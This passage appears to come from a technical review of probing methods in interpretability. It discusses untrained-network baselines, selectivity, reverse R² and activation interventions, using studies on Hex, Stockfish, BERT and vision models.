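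Selectivity also gives some indirect evidence about training. If every word has a random vector, a probe should find real parts of speech no easier to learn than made-up tags, so selectivity should be near zero, provided both sets of tags are equally common. A clearly positive value suggests that words with the same part of speech have similar activations, which random vectors would not produce.

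### Scrambled boards in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) adapted selectivity to the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling the cells of a hexagonal grid, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. A typical concept is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of them, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

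They probed an AlphaZero-style network with eight layers of 512 units for nine such patterns on a 9-by-9 board. For each pattern they generated 2,500 boards and kept about 500 for testing. The boards without the pattern had the same number of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were moved at random. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. They then ran the network on the scrambled boards and trained new probes to predict the original labels. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no recognisable Hex patterns.

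A linear probe on the raw board should score the same on the original and scrambled boards, because scrambling only changes the order of the inputs. A probe on an untrained network should also score the same on average if every first-layer unit takes input from every cell. Scrambling the cells is then equivalent to shuffling the first layer's random weights, and the shuffled weights are as likely to be drawn as the original ones. In this architecture, a selectivity reliably above zero is therefore evidence that training adapted the network to the layout of the board. This reasoning does not apply to convolutional networks, because their units combine neighbouring cells even before training.

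Lovering and colleagues also found direct evidence of that adaptation in the first layer, where neighbouring cells began to have similar weights about halfway through training.

Selectivity was high for most patterns when they connected to the edges and so decided the game, and slightly lower when they did not. It was low for ladders, patterns that run along an edge, because probes also detected these easily on the scrambled boards. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the control task is easy. The measure can also exaggerate what the network learned, because a trained network was not trained on scrambled boards and may preserve less information about them than an untrained one would.

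To test whether the network could use the patterns, Lovering and colleagues set up boards on which only the correct replies would win. By the end of training, the player passed the tests for all the patterns that help to make connections. But in about a quarter of the tests for useless cells, it filled a cell that could not affect the result. Its play began to improve before probe accuracy did, apparently because its search program found the right moves before the network encoded the patterns. Good play therefore does not prove that a concept is decodable from the network. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board led to a mistake on that board.

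### Why "training added 5 points" is too quick

In the invented example, the trained network scores 90 per cent and the untrained baseline 85, but the 5-point difference is a poor measure of what training did. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so improvements become harder near the top. Going from 85 to 90 removes a third of the errors, whereas going from 60 to 65 removes only an eighth. If 8 per cent of the labels were wrong in a way that no probe could predict, the highest possible score would be 92 per cent, and training would have gained 5 of the 7 points available.

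The two probes may also be right about different examples. On 1,000 test positions, the trained network's probe is right about 900 and the untrained network's about 850. Both could be right on as few as 750 of the same positions, leaving 150 that only the trained network's probe gets right and 100 that only the untrained network's probe does. For example, the untrained network's probe might predict a mate threat from material, while the trained network's probe responds to the squares around the king. Comparing the probes' answers position by position, or testing them on positions where material is equal, would reveal this.

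Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's assumes that training kept the random features and added to them. But training may have replaced them. All of the trained network's 90 per cent could then come from learned features, even though random features would have been enough for 85 per cent.

Probes that reach the same score can also differ in how many labelled examples they need. A probe might need 200 positions to reach 85 per cent on the trained network but 20,000 on the untrained one. Zhang and Bowman found differences of this kind when they used only 1 per cent of the labelled sentences. Even identical learning curves would not show whether the trained network uses the concept.

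### The Stockfish study and the case against the untrained baseline

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, found that an untrained baseline did not help to identify the concepts that mattered for playing chess. They studied the small neural network that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. They trained it once on a full set of positions and then six more times, each time leaving out every position in which one particular concept held. Each restricted version played 9,000 games against the regular one. The rating points it lost, on the Elo scale used in chess, served as the measure of the concept's importance:

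| Missing concept | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are between 3.3 and 3.8 points, so the loss for the dark-square pawns, a concept they chose for its irrelevance, is not significant. A loss of 31.6 points corresponds to scoring about 45.5 per cent against the regular version. Pálsson and Björnsson then probed the regular network, the restricted networks and an untrained one, and calculated how well three measures correlated with importance:

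| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Minus accuracy on the untrained network | Minus accuracy on the network trained without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the untrained score slightly lowered the correlation for every probe, but with only six concepts, these figures are very uncertain. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.3 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69, −0.4 to 0.96 for 0.64, and 0.06 to 0.98 for 0.83. These intervals are too wide to tell whether subtracting the untrained score helps or harms.

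Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted each concept's importance from the other five. Predictions based on linear-probe accuracy had an average error of 9.6 Elo points, and subtracting the untrained score raised it to 10.5. Always guessing the average of the other five would give an error of 10.2, so neither linear measure helped much. Subtracting the restricted network's score reduced the error to 5.7 points, and to 3.7 with the neural-network probe.

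The restricted network has an advantage in this comparison because the same retraining produced both the Elo loss and the drop in probe accuracy. If one restricted network happened to train badly, both its Elo and its probe accuracy could fall. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, and a researcher who has done it can measure the concept's importance directly by having the network play games.

The network is also shallow, and Pálsson and Björnsson probed only its second layer, because after that it splits into eight paths for different stages of the game. Simple facts about the pieces should be easy to decode this close to the input, even with random weights, and some of those facts are vital for good play. Subtracting the untrained score therefore penalises concepts that are both simple and important. This is a good reason not to use the untrained baseline to judge a concept's importance,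 but it can still be used to judge whether training made the concept decodable.

The restricted networks, trained on positions that lacked a particular concept, are a useful baseline for the narrower question of whether experience of that concept made it more decodable. Probe accuracy was noticeably lower in these networks for the queen and the pair of bishops. It hardly changed for the less important concepts, so learning from other positions was apparently enough to make them as decodable as before.

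In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson showed that training can make a concept harder for a linear probe to find without destroying the information. They trained a network to compress a 768-bit chess board into 32 numbers and reconstruct it. As training continued, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the reconstructed board showed this more reliably. The accuracy of a neural-network probe tracked the improvement better. A trained network that scores below its untrained baseline on a linear probe may therefore have encoded the concept nonlinearly.

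### Can any baseline settle the matter?

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that no existing baseline can show that a language model represents grammar. ("Linear context" means the words next to a given word, in order.) They trained small neural-network probes to identify a word's neighbours from BERT's activations for that word alone. At the best layers, the probes identified the next word 62 per cent of the time and the previous word 51 per cent of the time. At the input layer, accuracy was about 12 per cent or less.

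A probe for grammar could therefore get the answer from the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann say that anyone claiming to have found grammatical structure should be able to rule out this explanation. Random word vectors and control tasks only measure how much the probe can memorise. The model's input layer lacks information about the neighbouring words, so a higher score on a later layer is weak evidence of grammatical structure.

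They consider untrained networks that mix words together a stronger but still insufficient baseline. A trained network can differ from an untrained one in more than grammar. It may also store the neighbouring words more cleanly, or store different ones, and either change could raise the probe's score.

Zhang and Bowman's experiments provide some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Neighbouring words were easier to identify from an untrained LSTM than from any trained one, yet the trained networks did better on grammar. A more exact record of the neighbours cannot explain that advantage, although a more useful selection of context still might.

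Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction the argument depends on, between learning a task from activations and extracting the structure they contain. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that results from restricted probes can only show how easily a probe learns the task, and recommend studying that directly. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov have proposed one way to do so, which measures how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. Fewer bits are needed when a probe can learn the task from few examples.

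Ease of learning is also difficult to compare fairly. With up to 1,024 labelled examples, Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes named grammatical links better from BERT's input layer than from its sixth layer, but with more data they did better from the sixth. Kunz and Kuhlmann also doubled the length of each input vector in ELMo, an older language model, by repeating it. With up to about 2,000 examples, probes did better on the doubled vectors than on the first layer that takes context into account, although the repetition added no information. Repeating the input probably doubles the effect of every training step. After training on all the examples, probes scored about 73 per cent on both the original and doubled vectors and 86 on the contextual layer.

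If a probe on the trained network reliably does better than one on the untrained network under fair conditions, training has made the concept's labels easier to predict with a linear readout. The untrained baseline does not have to isolate grammar to support this conclusion. Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection applies when the researcher goes on to say which property of the activations was responsible for the improvement.

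### How much of the activations the concepts explain

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that go beyond whether a probe can find a concept. Reverse R² turns the regression around and predicts the activations from the concepts:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − Vz − c‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

where h is the list of activations, z is the list of concept values, V and c are the best-fitting weights and offsets, and E is an average over inputs. A layer of 768 activations might contain 12 independent concepts, each in its own unit, and 756 unrelated features with the same variance. Forward R² would be 1, but reverse R² would be only 12/768, or 0.016.

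Reverse R² has a ceiling that depends on the network. A linear function of r independent concepts can vary in at most r directions. The r directions that capture the most variance in the activations are the first r principal components, so reverse R² cannot exceed their share of the total variance. Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling gives the fraction of the attainable variance that the concepts explain.

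Spectral concentration measures how closely the leading directions follow the concepts. Kutluozen and colleagues rescale the r leading components to equal variance and calculate reverse R² for those components alone. The result is the share of each component's variance that is linear in the concepts, averaged across the r components.

The last test is transfer, which involves fitting a probe on scenes in one drawing style, applying it to scenes in another and checking whether its predictions still follow the true positions.

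In their simulation with two hidden numbers, forward R² was 1.00 for all networks with 1,024 units, but reverse R² separated them:

| Network | Reverse R² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| Trained without weight decay | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Untrained | About 0.2 | 0.25 |

The trained networks differ because weight decay penalizes large weights. A network needs large output weights to read a concept from a direction with little variance, so a network trained with weight decay tends to put the two numbers in its leading directions. The network trained without weight decay also has to compute both numbers for its task, so a reverse R² well below 1 does not show that a concept is unimportant to a network.

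The untrained network's reverse R² was low, but it was about 80 per cent of Kutluozen and colleagues' ceiling. Its spectral concentration was 0.71 at this width, compared with 0.16 at a width of four units. Even with random weights, the leading directions of a wide network followed the two hidden numbers fairly closely, although most of the variance lay in other directions.

For the 12 object positions in SVG-World, reverse R² was 0.18 for pretrained DINOv3 and 0.02 for an untrained copy. This gap is proportionally much larger than the one in forward R², and it doesn't depend much on the penalty, because the reverse probe's inputs are the same 12 positions for both networks. With cross-validated penalties, and averaged over the two drawing styles, the results were:

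| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | – |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 | – |

Pretraining clearly made the positions more prominent than they are in a random network, but they are about as prominent in the raw pixels, where they explain a larger share of the ceiling. As with forward R², the pretrained network seems to lose less information than the random one rather than create new structure, so the stronger tests need an input baseline too.

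Transfer to the other style is perhaps the best evidence of learning here, though far from perfect. When Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions to suit the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other for the pretrained network, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks. But the test did not separate every model from its untrained copy. The image model CLIP's correlation was 0.34 after training and 0.31 before, and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one (0.46 against 0.27).

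On simpler images, an untrained network can instead have a higher reverse R² than a pretrained one. On dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on black backgrounds, reverse R² was 0.61 for untrained DINOv3 and 0.09 for the pretrained version. A single object's position and size account for much of the variation in such images, so a network whose representation stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything.

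The result also depends on how researchers encode the concepts. On 3D Shapes, the untrained network's reverse R² was 0.56 higher than the pretrained network's when Kutluozen and colleagues represented circular properties, such as hue, by a sine and a cosine. When they used a single number for each property, the pretrained network's was 0.08 higher. They therefore warn against using reverse R² as a general score of a network's quality.

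They also stress that low scores rule out only one kind of organisation, in which the chosen concepts linearly account for most of the variance. A network may score low and still encode a concept faithfully, along a curve or in a direction with little variance. High scores do not prove that the network is organised around the concepts either.

### Changing the activations

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers can shift its activations along the probe's direction, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello. If the output changes as it would for a real change in the concept, and shifts of the same size in other directions have less effect, the network probably uses something in that direction. The pin study shows why other directions need to be tested, since its comparison direction had a larger effect than the probe's.

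The direction that is best for reading a concept is often not the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. Take two units with activations

h1 = z + n and h2 = n,

where z is the concept and n is an unrelated feature. A probe recovers z exactly as h1 − h2, so its direction is (1, −1). A real change in z affects only h1 and moves the activations along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises z by 2 but also lowers n by 1, so a change in the output might come from n. The reverse regression gives (1, 0), which makes it a better guide for an intervention in this case.

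Correlated features cause the same problem in real networks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for horses, collected images without horses that it had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to recognise only these mistakes. They did this for 148 concepts. Although the second probes' training images contained no examples of the original concept, these probes detected it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes.

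The ordinary and misled probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. For comparison, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a similarity of 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets. Intervening along the horse direction may therefore change how the network responds to fields and fences as well as to horses.

Elazar and colleagues' method for removing a concept removes only what linear probes can find. Pálsson and Björnsson note that later layers could recover some of the removed properties, presumably from nonlinear traces. They also cite Kumar, Tan and Sharma, who found that removal guided by probes can leave some of a concept behind and destroy other features that the network needs. Whether the output changes after removal is therefore weak evidence of whether the network relies on the concept.

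Intervening on the trained network alone also cannot show that training was responsible. Shifting an untrained network's activations changes its output too, because every later layer depends on them. Running the same intervention on untrained copies would show whether training made the output respond sensibly.

### Why training might make concepts linear

Two accounts from 2026 try to explain why linear probes work so well on trained networks. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) attribute this to the transformer architecture. A transformer's output layer computes a weighted sum of the final activations for each possible next token, and its attention layers also pass information through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har prove that any feature such a map can extract in every context must lie in a fixed set of directions.

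The theorem has limited reach because its definition requires features to be linearly decodable. It also holds for untrained transformers, since they have the same linear maps. For example, word identity in a random transformer meets its conditions. The theorem therefore describes the form a decodable feature takes but does not explain why training makes more features decodable.

Saurez and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, training a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. With some random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. An accurate network with a linear output layer must make the answer linearly decodable in its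 final activations, but a nonlinear output layer removes that requirement.

That requirement applies to the answer, not to every concept the network uses to reach it. Transformers contain nonlinear layers, which can combine features much as the small output network did. If a nonlinear layer computed a concept such as "exactly one side still has its queen" together with the next step, that concept could affect the output without ever being linearly decodable.

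Saurez and colleagues also compared the activations for a word such as "France" with those for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of classes, in between 86 and 98 per cent of the attention heads in the language model LLaMA3-8B, the activations for a description were closer to those for its own class's word than to those for the other classes' words. A network with random word vectors should show no such consistent pattern, because its vectors for "France" and "Eiffel" are unrelated, so the similarity must come from training.

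*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) gives a larger role to the training objective, cross-entropy, which is the standard penalty for assigning low probability to the correct next token. The paper considers a network with too few dimensions to keep every combination in a fixed set of input combinations. In such a network, training preferentially keeps combinations that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, a combination's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is.

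In the paper's tests on synthetic data, trained transformers and pretrained language models, the favoured directions became the easiest to read with a linear probe. In the controlled tests, they were also the most effective for steering the network's behaviour. The theory generally identifies a set of directions rather than individual named concepts, so a concept a researcher chooses may match that set only partly.

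This account fits well with the theory of random features. Random weights spread a layer's capacity over all combinations of inputs, and training can concentrate it on a few. The gain over an untrained baseline should be largest for combinations that are common and useful, and small for concepts that are linear in the input. Rare or useless combinations might even become harder to decode, as Hermann and Lampinen found for features that a task did not require. Researchers could test this by estimating in advance how common and how useful many chess concepts are, then checking whether the product of the two estimates predicts how much training improves each probe.
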